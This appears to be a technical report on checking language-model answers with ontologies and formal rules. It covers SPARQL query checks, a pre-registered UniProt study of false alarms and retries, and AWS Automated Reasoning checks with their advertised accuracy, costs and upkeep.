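| Tasks solved | No retry | Retries with feedback | Fresh retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
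| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

The smaller model seems to do 12.2 percentage points better with feedback than with no retry, but it does 6.1 points worse than with fresh retries. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The larger model did about equally well with either kind of retry, and Verma found that the disadvantage of feedback shrank as first attempts improved.

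In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied 290 harder cases, in which even smaller models had already failed eight times. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, but when the model saw its failed code, it solved only 8. Adding the test results raised this to 26, while adding generic advice instead raised it only to 11. Specific information about the error therefore helped only enough to cancel the harm from showing the failed code.

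General guidance may work as well as feedback on a particular error. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports that models recovered from failures about equally often whether they received fixed guidance, feedback from other failures or feedback matched to the type of failure. For database queries, a first prompt that tells the model to check the direction of every relation is therefore worth testing.

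These results may not carry over to GPT-4, let alone to current models. Fresh retries help only if the model's errors vary. If GPT-4 reads "sold by agent" backward every time, retrying without an explanation will produce the same query, but adding the explanation could lead the model to correct it. Orzechowski and colleagues have since rerun the query check's rules with newer models.

### Answers that are consistent but false

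In the insurance test, the system returned an answer only after the query had passed the check, so every wrong answer came from a query that satisfied all the rules. These errors, which the check missed, made up 19.44% of all results and 21% of the answers returned.

Full reasoning would not close this gap, because a reasoner only detects contradictions between statements. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) lists what HermiT verifies, such as whether classes that should be separate overlap, whether restrictions conflict and whether a class can have members. None of these checks compares a statement with the world. Ann's ontology has no axioms about doses, so a prescription for 100 grams of doxycycline is as consistent as one for 100 milligrams. An axiom that sets a maximum dose would catch this mistake, but not a dose within the limit that is wrong for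 Ann.

A stricter test accepts a statement only if it follows from the ontology. The difference shows in three statements about Ann:

| Statement | Result | Passes a consistency check | Passes the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has a prescription for amoxicillin. | Contradicts the ontology | No | No |
| Ann has no prescription for amoxicillin. | Follows from the ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Ann has a prescription for doxycycline. | Neither | Yes | No |

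*OA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that lets a model use the stricter test. The model submits a statement, and the reasoner returns "Entailed" or "Not Entailed". "Not Entailed" covers both false statements and statements that the ontology leaves open. The test suits questions that the ontology can settle, such as whether doxycycline is a tetracycline, but it would reject every new prescription for Ann, because her ontology does not imply which drug she should take.

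Both tests also assume that the stored facts are true. The SPARQL-LLM paper gives an example from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. When asked for the most populous country, the system correctly searched only among countries but returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data listed as a country. The benchmark's reference query did not limit the search to countries and returned an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. An axiom that no country is an international organization would expose the Commonwealth's misclassification only if the data also listed it as an international organization.

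A query can also answer the wrong question, like the one that returned people born in Dublin instead of the city's founder. When the question was when Apollo 11 landed on the moon, the benchmark's reference query looked up the launch date, which would satisfy the same rules as the landing date. To find the mistake, a program would have to compare the query with the user's question, and that would again require translating ordinary English.

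## A pre-registered comparison of ontologies as prompt text and as checks

In 2024, Allemang and Sequeda's query check raised GPT-4's accuracy, but they did not report how often it flagged correct queries. In October 2026, Orzechowski and colleagues published a study that counted flags on both wrong and correct answers, using newer models and ontologies from several sources. With the official ontology of the protein database UniProt, their checks flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Putting the same ontology in the prompt helped one weak model a great deal but did not help the strongest models.

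### Three sources of ontology

The researchers used the curated ontology exactly as UniProt publishes it, with its domain, range and disjointness axioms. For comparison, a program derived a second ontology from the data by counting which classes each relation connects. This second ontology allows a combination of classes and relation only if it occurs at least five times in the data.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more ontologies from the same counts and a sample of the data, for less than a dollar each. For three of them, the researchers first replaced the names in the data summary with meaningless ones, to make it harder for Claude to recall UniProt's published ontology.

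Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models each answered 210 test questions three times, for a total of 4,410 attempts. A program generated the questions from templates, along with queries that return the correct answers. A third of the questions were simple lookups, and the rest combined several facts, filters or totals. Each model worked as an agent that could run SPARQL queries and look at the results before submitting an answer. In 3,383 attempts, the models submitted an answer with a query that software could check.

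The checks applied the closed-world reading to both the query and the data it matched. They tested classes, domains, ranges and disjointness, and flagged any class or relation that the ontology did not declare. After a flag, the agent had one more attempt, with either a specific message about the broken constraint or just the request "Please re-check your answer."

Strong models make few mistakes, so the researchers also damaged correct queries on purpose. They inserted invented identifiers, swapped one class, relation or constant for another, or changed the meaning, for example by replacing the smallest value with the largest. They tested 9,753 damaged queries whose answers had changed and 3,630 correct ones.

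### A catch, a false alarm and a miss

The paper illustrates the possible outcomes with three questions about Dublin and a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person.

| Question | What the model's query looks up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Catch: a city cannot have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | False alarm: the data use this relation, but the ontology does not declare it |
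| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Miss: all the classes fit |

A program could catch this error without an ontology, because Dublin has no birth date in the data and the query returns no rows. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore compared every check with the simple rule of retrying when a query returns no rows.

They also compared each check with flagging answers at random. Of the 3,383 answers that software could check, 15.5% were wrong, so random flags would be right 15.5% of the time, and a useful check's flags have to be right more often.

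### What the researchers registered in advance

Before running any test questions, the researchers fixed five claims about UniProt, the statistical tests, and the smallest differences they would consider important, so that they could not choose the most flattering comparison afterward. Two of the claims have two parts.

| Registered comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Established? |
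|---|---|---|
| False alarms: curated minus data-derived | +8.6 (6.0 to 11.2) | Yes |
| Swaps of type caught: curated minus data-derived | −22.3 (−23.5 to −21.0) | Yes |
| False alarms: curated minus Claude's ontologies from masked names | +15.7 (13.7 to 17.9) | Yes |
| Accuracy with the ontology in the prompt: curated minus data-derived | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.9) | Yes |
| The same difference is within 3 points for both Sonnet and Qwen3.8 | −0.8 (−2.7 to 0.9) and −1.1 (−4.2 to 1.9) | No |
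| Using both checks detects more, on balance, than the curated check alone | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.4) | No |
| A specific message improves accuracy more than a generic one | +0.2 (−3.2 to 3.1) | No |

Simulations had shown that the last three comparisons would probably be inconclusive. The combined check also had to beat the data-derived check alone, but it did 10.6 points worse.

The first three rows come from the artificial faults. The researchers made no formal prediction about the catch and false-alarm rates on the agents' own answers, including the 18.9% and 16.8%, so those rates are exploratory. So are all results on other graphs and on questions written by people.

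Two features of the design favor the data-derived ontology in the first two rows. It comes from the same data the checks run on, so it cannot flag any pattern that occurs there at least five times. The researchers also created the swaps from its record of which classes and relations occur together, so nearly all the swaps produced patterns absent from the data. For swaps between closely related items, such as two relations that share a class, the curated ontology caught only 1.3 points fewer than the data-derived one, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

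The comparison with Claude's masked ontologies has a similar limitation, because their domain and range axioms are a subset of the data-derived ones and so also start out fitted to the data. A check that flags few queries can also keep its false-alarm rate low more easily, and the masked ontologies caught fewer faults than the curated one among queries that still returned rows.

### Checking the agents' own answers

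The table shows how the checks performed on answers the models gave without an ontology in the prompt. The last column counts wrong answers that became correct after a retry and correct answers that became wrong. For the ontology checks, the retries used the specific message.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right | Fixed / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
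| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| Both ontologies | 19.5% | 17.8% | 16.7% | 30 / 5 |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |
| *SPARQL-LLM*'s check | 5.5% | 6.5% | 13.5% | 2 / 1 |

The curated ontology's flags were right 17.1% of the time, only 1.6 points more often than random flags, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points. It flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones, so 83% of its flags were false. The paper mentions that Google requires fewer than 10% of the warnings from its code-review tools to be false, because developers otherwise stop trusting them.

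Still, acting on these poor flags did slightly more good than harm. The retries fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and corrupted only 1.0% of the flagged correct ones. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, a study of repairs to SQL queries, give a formula that combines these rates:

change in accuracy = (wrong answers flagged × share fixed − correct answers flagged × share corrupted) / all answers

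For the curated check, this is (99 × 0.283 − 480 × 0.010) / 4,410, or about half a percentage point. Each additional correct answer required about 25 retries, and the median retry used 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds.

Accurate flags are not enough to make retries succeed. The data-derived check's flags were right almost twice as often as the curated check's, but the retries fixed only three answers.

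The judge was the agent's own model, which reviewed the question, query, results and answer. It found more than twice as many errors as the curated ontology, with about as many false alarms. But when the agents received its reasons, they made 83 correct answers wrong and fixed only 40 wrong ones. About 18% of its false alarms led an agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, compared with 1% for the curated check. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps a model finds it harder to dismiss a plausible argument about what the question means than a message about an undeclared relation.

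The generic request to re-check did nearly as well as the specific message. It fixed 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers and corrupted 0.2% of the flagged correct ones, a net gain of about 19 answers, compared with 23 for the specific message. It is therefore unclear whether the ontology contributed anything. If the generic request had the same effect on unflagged answers, asking the agents to re-check every answer would fix about 106 and corrupt about six, though the flagged answers may not be typical. Nobody tested re-checking every answer, but it would be the fairest comparison for a check whose flags are close to random.

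Ontologies written by a model were unpredictable as checks. Claude drafted three from the original names, with the same material each time. Two flagged fewer than one in ten wrong answers, while the other flagged 43.4% of wrong answers and 24.3% of correct ones. On the artificial faults, ontologies by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8 did worse than Claude's, flagging about 60% of correct queries on average, compared with 10.3%.

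### Why the curated ontology flagged correct answers

Turning on the curated ontology's axioms one kind at a time shows where the false alarms came from:

| Checks in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Classes, domains and ranges | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| The same, with disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All of these, plus undeclared terms | 18.9% | 16.8% |

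Domain and range axioms helped least. Their flags were right slightly less often than random ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Flags about classes and undeclared terms were right 8 percentage points more often than random ones. A check limited to these two kinds might be worth using, but this conclusion was drawn after seeing the results, so it would need a new test. The disjointness axioms added no flags.

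Two annotators examined 32 false alarms from the study's four public graphs and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of those 28, the query used a term that the ontology did not declare. The other 11 came from the closed-world reading, in which a missing class counts as a violation.

Every curated ontology in the study conflicted with its own data in some way. UniProt's ontology requires a relation called "maximum" to have decimal values, but all 139 values in the data are integers. It also limits five relations to one value per subject, but thousands of subjects have two. These contradictions caused none of the 28 false alarms whose cause the annotators agreed on.

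Omissions from an ontology matter more. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, does not declare four relations that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in its data. The curated check flagged 63.0% of Sonnet's correct answers on Rhea but only 8.0% of its few wrong ones.

The worst case was a private graph with nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of which used a name other than the one in the ontology, mostly because somebody had renamed terms. The check flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, this false alarm rate rose to between 70% and 85%. The paper does not explain the rise, but domain and range axioms may have begun to apply to data that they had previously missed.

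Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers compare an ontology with a summary of its data before each release. This would take little effort and would expose missing terms like those in Rhea. A hospital that wanted to check prescriptions for patients like Ann would need to do the same with its own records. Otherwise, the software might reject a safe drug because nobody had added it to the ontology.

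### Why the checks missed errors

The artificial faults show which errors an ontology can detect. The last column shows how many faults random flagging would catch if it flagged as often as the curated check does on this collection.

| Type of fault | Query returned no rows | Curated ontology | Data-derived ontology | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 48.1% |
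| Swap for a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 48.0% |
| Constant swapped for one of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 47.9% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0% | 0% | 44.9% |

Neither ontology caught any of the 245 changes of meaning. A query for Ann's lowest dose uses the same classes and relations as a query for her highest, so no domain or range axiom can distinguish them. The judge caught all 41 changes of meaning that it reviewed, because it could compare the query with the question. But it also flagged 30% to 38% of the damaged queries that still gave the right answer.

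Retrying on empty results would have caught 79.2% of the artificial faults with no false alarms, more than any single ontology caught. It would have caught only 2.5% of the agents' own wrong answers, probably because an agent that sees an empty result tries another query before it submits an answer. Hong and colleagues found something similar in SQL, where only 3% of incorrect queries caused an error message. Most of the mistakes that remain in the agents' answers therefore look normal when the query runs.

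The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and that 13 had a wrong filter or scope, such as listing every drug Ann has ever taken instead of her current ones. They judged that a check of this kind could have detected almost none of the 64, even with a perfect ontology.

### The same ontologies in the prompt

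The researchers also put the ontologies in the agents' prompts, and each one fit in full. The table shows the share of UniProt questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No ontology | Curated | Data-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
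| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

Gemma gained by far the most. The published rates imply that, without an ontology, it submitted a checkable query in about 195 of its 630 attempts and was right in about half of those. Much of its gain could therefore come from completing more queries rather than following the axioms more closely. Sonnet had little room to improve, and Haiku did slightly worse with either ontology.

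On average, accuracy was 2.1 points lower with the curated ontology than with the data-derived one. This was one of the registered claims, but the difference is not very robust. Gemma accounts for more than half of it, and the average for the other six models is about 1 point. Under an earlier version of the scoring rules, the difference was 1.2 points and the interval included zero. On Rhea, the data-derived ontology was clearly better only for the two weakest models.

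The strong models may gain little because they already know UniProt. Without access to the data, Sonnet wrote queries that returned exactly the right result for 53.7% of the questions. When the researchers replaced all the names in Rhea with meaningless ones, Sonnet's accuracy without an ontology fell from 96.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.8's fell from 92.1% to 30.0%. But Sonnet answered every question correctly about the private graph, which was unfamiliar but had meaningful names. A capable agent can apparently learn a graph's structure by exploring it, as long as the names make sense.

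Using the same ontology in the prompt and the check made the check less useful. The share of wrong answers that the curated check caught was 14.3 points lower when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one. This exploratory result suggests that the models followed the axioms in the prompt, which left fewer errors that a check based on the same axioms could catch.

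The researchers therefore looked at the combination a developer would probably choose, with the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check. One retry raised accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point on average, but it lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a small graph about a company by 3.8 points.

### Harder questions written by people

The generated questions were easy for the best models. The researchers had tried to make them harder, aiming for Sonnet to get 50% to 80% of the practice questions right, but it scored 95.6% on the test. They also tested Sonnet and Qwen3.8 on a published collection of questions written by people, and most of the models' answers were wrong.

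| | Correct answers | Curated check: wrong / correct answers flagged | Flags right, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, UniProt | 11.8% | 34.3% / 11.7% | +8.7 points |
| Qwen3.8, UniProt | 9.0% | 35.3% / 4.3% | +10.7 points |
| Sonnet, Rhea | 11.9% | 41.8% / 41.7% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.8, Rhea | 9.2% | 35.3% / 46.4% | −3.2 points |

These scores probably understate the models' ability, because an answer had to match the reference exactly and the researchers screened only the generated questions for ambiguous wording.

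On UniProt, the curated check now worked better than random flags. About 95% of its flags on Sonnet's answers were right, mainly because nearly all the answers were wrong. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because Sonnet gave only about 60 correct answers. The data-derived check, which had fewer false alarms on the generated questions, caught 0.8% of Sonnet's errors on UniProt. On Rhea, where the ontology omits important relations, the curated check was again no better than random flags.

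### Why the Query Check helped in 2024 but flagged most answers in 2026

Orzechowski and colleagues also ran the eight rules of Allemang and Sequeda's Ontology-based Query Check on the UniProt answers. Together, they flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of correct ones. In 2024, the same method had raised GPT-4's accuracy on the insurance questions by almost 30 percentage points.

Most of the false alarms come from the last two rules. With only the first six, the check flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones, and its flags were right 6.9 percentage points more often than random flags would be. The last two rules flag queries that return identifiers. An internal identifier is the wrong answer for a business user who wants a policy number, but questions on UniProt often require identifiers, so there the rules flag correct answers.

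The models' error rates explain another part of the difference. In 2024, 57% of GPT-4's first queries were wrong, compared with 15.5% of the checkable answers in 2026. At the 2026 error rate, only 22% of the first six rules' flags are right. If the rules had the same catch and false-alarm rates at the 2024 error rate, 68% of their flags would be right.

Hong and colleagues tested existing repair methods on BIRD, a set of difficult database questions. One method, in which a model reviews and corrects its own query, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 58.2%, but lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 61.3% when applied to a stronger system's queries. More of the stronger system's queries were already correct, so the method could damage more of them, and the models tended to change any query they were told was wrong.

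But the error rate alone cannot explain the 2024 result. If the check had caught only 34.8% of GPT-4's wrong queries, repairing all of them would have raised accuracy by at most 20 points. The gain was almost 30 points, so the check must have caught at least 52% of the wrong queries. Evidently, a larger share of GPT-4's mistakes were ones these rules can detect, such as reversed relations. The 2026 agents could run a query with a reversed relation, see that it returned nothing and correct it themselves.

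The fit between ontology and data probably mattered too. In the insurance test, a mapping connected the ontology to every table and column, so undeclared terms were unlikely. UniProt's ontology and data have no such mapping.

*Ontology-Grounded Large Language Models for Reliable Querying of Wind Turbine Inspection Knowledge*, by Verstraeten, Chesterman and colleagues, describes another case where the ontology fits the data. Their software built an ontology and a graph from the same inspection reports, and a 13-billion-parameter model wrote queries about them. A version of the Query Check flagged only five of 50 queries, and the model repaired three of those. Verstraeten and colleagues did not test the system without the check or report how many of the flagged queries were correct.

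The two studies of the Query Check also measured different things, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Allemang and Sequeda measured accuracy after repairs, whereas Orzechowski and colleagues measured false alarms but did not let the agents retry after the Query Check flagged a query. The Query Check's effect on accuracy with current models is therefore unknown. It could even improve accuracy, since the agents rarely made a correct answer wrong after the curated check flagged it.

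Similarly, *SPARQL-LLM*'s developers found that accuracy fell when they removed its check, but on the UniProt answers the check's flags were right slightly less often than random ones. The check uses a schema drawn from the data, so a poor fit between ontology and data is less likely to explain this result. The agents had probably already corrected most of the errors the check looks for.

Even when an ontology fits its data well, checking a query against it cannot detect a change of meaning. In the wind-turbine test, one question was how many findings each turbine had. The model's query did not group the results by turbine, so it returned one row instead of 15. The query still passed the check because all its classes and relations were correct.

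## Reports from systems in use

Companies sell and use software that ties language models to formal rules, in telecommunications, logistics, finance and education. Nearly all the published results come from the companies that build or sell the software, and none compares a system in daily use with the same system without its rules. The reports are more informative about costs and new kinds of failure than about the effect of the rules.

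### A telecom company's knowledge graph

*Using off-the-shelf LLMs to query enterprise data by progressively revealing ontologies* (Civili, Sherkhonov and Stirewalt, 2024) describes a system that answers questions from the knowledge graph of a large US telecom provider. The paper does not name the company, but it takes the size of the company's ontology from a talk about AT&T. The ontology has about 500 classes and 1,000 relations, or more than 7,000 axioms in OWL, compared with 11 classes and fewer than 30 relations in Sequeda and colleagues' insurance benchmark.

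An ontology of this size did not fit in a typical prompt at the time, and Civili and colleagues also noticed that models invented more as the ontology grew. Their software therefore reveals the ontology step by step:

1. The model reads a short description of the ontology in plain English and picks the classes and relations that seem relevant to the question.
2. Software extracts the matching part of the formal ontology. The model writes a SPARQL query if this part is detailed enough, and otherwise lists the classes and links it still needs.
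3. Software searches the ontology for paths that connect the missing pieces, adds them and asks again.
4. When nothing is missing, the model writes the final query. If the list of missing pieces stays the same for two steps, the system gives up.

Giving up is safer than answering without the ontology, which the Brazilian payment chatbot did when nothing matched. But the rules appear only in the prompt, and the paper describes no check on the finished query.

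Civili and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of queries were good, with little or no invented content. They give no figures and don't compare the method with any other. All three work for RelationalAI, which sells knowledge-graph software. The case shows that the method can run on a real ontology of this size, but not how often it fails.

### How a policy document becomes rules

The best-documented commercial product is Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It checks a model's finished answer against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) explains how it works and reports AWS's own tests of it.

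The product uses variables and if-then rules instead of an OWL ontology, and an SMT solver instead of a description-logic reasoner. An SMT solver is a program that tests whether formulas about numbers and categories can all be true together. The solver lets the product calculate fees, which OWL can't do.

A language model reads the policy document in pieces and turns each usable statement into variables and rules. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. In *Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning Checks*, Gerardo Arroyo, a member of AWS's program for outside developers, got 55 rules and 70 variables from a sample expense policy. A limit of $250 a night for hotels on international trips became "if accommodationType is equal to INTERNATIONAL_TRAVEL, then accommodationCostPerNight is no more than 250".

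Many policies are less precise. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), two researchers at AWS, discuss the rule that all requests to a payment service must be "authenticated". This could mean that any valid password or key is enough, or that both computers must present certificates. A formal rule that is too weak lets violations through, and one that is too strong rejects correct behavior. The researchers had experts judge 20 translated security rules. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe rule in five cases. Their method, which compares the candidates by logical strength, gave a safe rule in all 20, though a later check of 152 other rules found at least three unsafe choices.

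To check an answer, three language models separately translate it into stated facts and a conclusion. By default, all three translations must agree. The solver then returns one of four main results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the stated facts. |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them. |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false. |
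| Impossible | The stated facts already contradict the rules. |

"Valid" is therefore a stricter result than mere consistency, and a recommendation of doxycycline for Ann would be only "satisfiable".

An and colleagues give an example in which this strictness helps. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot about visiting a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. Entry costs $35.75 after tax with the ordinary senior discount. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, and the visitor can get in for $35.34 by using 15 of them, even though using credits reduces the discount. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now old, accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

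### What the advertised 99% refers to

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the figure. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, says the figure applies to "unambiguous translations" into logic.

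The closest published figure is what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

They tested the product on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each. It approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%, but a program that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The product approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

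| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS product, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| AWS product, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| Approving nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An approval is informative, since 94.4% of approved answers were correct, compared with 67% of all answers. A missing approval is very weak evidence of an error, because 36% of unapproved answers were wrong, compared with 33% of all answers. A developer who blocked every unapproved answer would stop 98.2% of wrong answers but also 85.1% of correct ones.

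AWS set a target of 99% soundness and argues that, in a regulated industry, approving a wrong answer is far worse than sending a correct one to a person. That is reasonable when a bank promises an interest rate, but the ranking depends heavily on the target. At 98%, the three judges would also have qualified, and they approved more than twice as many correct answers.

Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules for this test, which probably lowered the scores. The wrong answers were also artificial. The researchers made most of them by removing a condition or reversing a conclusion, and they acknowledge that real mistakes may look different.

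### Blocked answers and unchecked claims

An and colleagues also tested the product on Ryanair's refund policy, with 62 statements and question-answer pairs. They took some from the policy, had a language model generate others and asked three people to write the rest, so the test did not involve real customers. With uncorrected rules, the product approved 11 of 44 correct answers and two wrong ones. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. An and colleagues held back only about a third of the test items, so the rest may have influenced the revisions.

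In one case, the rules blocked a correct answer. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated. A later passage lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The software turned these two passages into separate rules. When the chatbot promised a refund to a passenger who had been denied boarding, the product returned "impossible". As in description logic, the later statement can't cancel the earlier one, so someone has to write each exception into the general rule.

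A model can also revise an answer that fails a check. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of answers found valid from 9% to 46%. The same product generated the feedback and checked the revised answers. The researchers compared its feedback with feedback from other checkers on a different set of questions, but they did not compare it with retries without feedback.

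An approved answer can still contain unchecked claims. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The product may mark this claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. It only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to handle any blocking.

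Arroyo ran into the same problem when asking how much vacation a new employee gets. The model answered 15 days and added general remarks, for instance that there might be a 90-day waiting period. One finding was "valid", but it covered only the empty statement "true", and the remarks were listed as untranslated text. The 15-day figure was only "satisfiable". Arroyo nevertheless describes it as mathematically verified, apparently because all three translations agreed, but agreement on what a sentence means does not show that it follows from the policy.

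In the solver's example for that finding, the employee had −1 years of service. The policy grants 15 days for zero to two years, so the answer probably did not follow from the rules because none of them excluded negative service. An omission like this is obvious to a person but can block a correct answer.

### What customers report

Businesses seem increasingly interested in ontologies. The South Korean article *AI 에이전트의 다음 병목은 '맥락'… 기업 AX, 온톨로지 다시 본다* (임, 2026) attributes this to AI agents, which need to know what a company means by "customer" or "contract" and when an action needs approval. The article also promotes a trade conference on the subject and gives no evidence that ontologies make agents more reliable.

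AWS describes several customers of its product in *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*:

| Who uses it | What it checks | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's delivery business | Proposals for vehicle chargers | Review takes minutes, not about 8 hours | Manual review |
| Lucid Motors, a carmaker | Financial forecasts | Forecasts take under a minute, not weeks | Manual forecasting |
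| First Education & Technology Group | Replies to students | Delay of 1.5 seconds, not 8 to 13; up to 80% less work to set up rules | Not specified |

All three results concern time or effort, and none shows how many wrong answers the rules caught or how many correct ones they blocked. At Lucid, the forecasting software could account for the entire gain in speed, since a check can only add time. To measure the rules' effect, a company would need to run the same system with and without them, much as the AgentOnto study compared two uses of one ontology.

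The sources also have an interest in good results. AWS charges for each check, and the first customer in the table belongs to AWS's parent company. The consulting firm PwC worked on the other two projects and was AWS's partner when the product launched.

### Tests in finance and health care

Two controlled tests suggest that clearer rules can help even when no solver checks the answer. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), who both work for AWS, used the AWS product to turn accounting rules into logic, then put the rules in the prompt of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. No solver verified the answers, although the "VER" in the name stands for "verified". On a set of financial questions, accuracy rose from 52.4% with document search alone to 94.7% with the complete system. The rules accounted for 4.3 points of the gain, and the agent's calculator and other tools accounted for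 most of the rest.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns company policies into explicit conditions and applies them by logic. The system detected violations much better than prompting did. But just rewriting a policy more precisely, and still leaving the decision to the language model, raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. When a company reports that formal rules improved its chatbot, part of the gain may therefore come from stating the policy more precisely.

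Tao, Fenn and colleagues tested C-Mind, a therapy chatbot in which a knowledge graph governs the clinical decisions and a language model writes the replies. According to Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026), the system directed 99.1% of 117 written cases to suitable care. It recognized all 18 high-risk cases but stopped the conversation in only 16. The model gave unrequested clinical lectures in every turn without the graph and in 9% of turns with it.

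The patients were simulated or existed only on paper, so this is not yet a report from use. In a set of deliberately difficult messages, the crisis detector also caught 96.7% of crises and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the other messages. If these rates held in practice and one conversation in 100 involved a crisis, fewer than one in five alarms would be real.

### Delay, construction and upkeep

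An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, mostly because three models translate each answer. Arroyo's request took 11.4 seconds in total. The product also can't start checking until the answer is complete, so a chatbot can't show its reply word by word.

Estimates of the work of creating the rules differ widely. In *Prove It, Part 3* (2026), Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues promise startups that they can go from a document to working checks in 30 minutes, but AWS's own researchers spent several hours revising a single airline's refund policy. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At one minute per rule, an expert would need more than 24 hours to read all the rules. Language models can also draft full ontologies, but in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne found redundant structures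 and poor design in drafts based on insurance contracts.

The rules also need upkeep. Customers told AWS that repeated tuning was the hardest part of developing a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the product approved parental leave for a part-time employee because no rule excluded part-time staff. In another, a policy had two variables for length of service, "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", and the translating models did not all use the same one. The renamed terms in Orzechowski and colleagues' private graph caused a similar problem on a larger scale.

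In June 2026, AWS introduced a tool that proposes changes to the rules and tries them on the customer's saved tests until the failing tests pass. A person must approve the changes. This saves experts from editing formulas by hand, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. The tests also need updating when the rules change. If a company shortens the service required for parental leave from 12 months to six and forgets to update a test, the tool may treat the correct new rule as an error.
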